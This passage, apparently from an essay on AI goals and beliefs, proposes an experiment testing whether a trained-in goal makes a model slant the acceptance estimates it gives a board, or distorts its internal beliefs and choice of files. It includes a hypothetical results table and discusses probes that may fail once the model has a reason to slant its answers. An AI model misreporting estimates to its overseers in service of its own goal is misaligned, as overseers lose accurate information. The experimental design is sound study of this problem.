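None of the studies described here gives a model a goal that conflicts with people's wishes and then measures its internal estimate of those wishes. Such an experiment could follow the design of the Farmers and Bakers experiment. Researchers would collect files on many real households that had faced a plan like the flooding, but withhold each household's decision from the model. They would train some copies of the model on a goal that is easier to achieve if households accept the plan, and others on a goal that is easier to achieve if they refuse,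 then give every copy the same files. Training the goals in rather than just stating them in a prompt would reduce the risk that the model was only playing a part.

The table shows what the researchers might find for households with a 30 per cent chance of accepting, if the goal shifted the odds as strongly as in the earlier example with θ = 1. In each cell, the first number is for copies that gain from acceptance and the second for copies that gain from refusal.

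| What the goal affects | Internal estimate of acceptance | Estimate given to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Only what the model says | 30% / 30% | 54% / 14% |
| What the model believes | 54% / 14% | 54% / 14% |

The internal estimate would be the difficult part to measure. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained when nothing is at stake could fail once the model has a reason to slant its answers. A probe trained on households' actual decisions might instead recover accurate information that the model holds but doesn't use. The researchers would therefore have to change the internal estimate and see whether the model's plans changed with it. For example, if they raised the estimated chance of refusal, a system with the goal of flooding the meadow should start preparing for a blockade.

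Researchers could also let some copies choose which files to open. If the copies' estimates differed only when they chose their own files, the goal would have affected what they learned and not how they interpreted it. Because researchers can run a model on the same file thousands of times, they could detect a bias as small as the one Thaler found in people.

In a harder version, the model would estimate what the households thought after living with the result for a year. Training data would contain few such answers to correct a convenient guess, so a goal could influence the estimate more.
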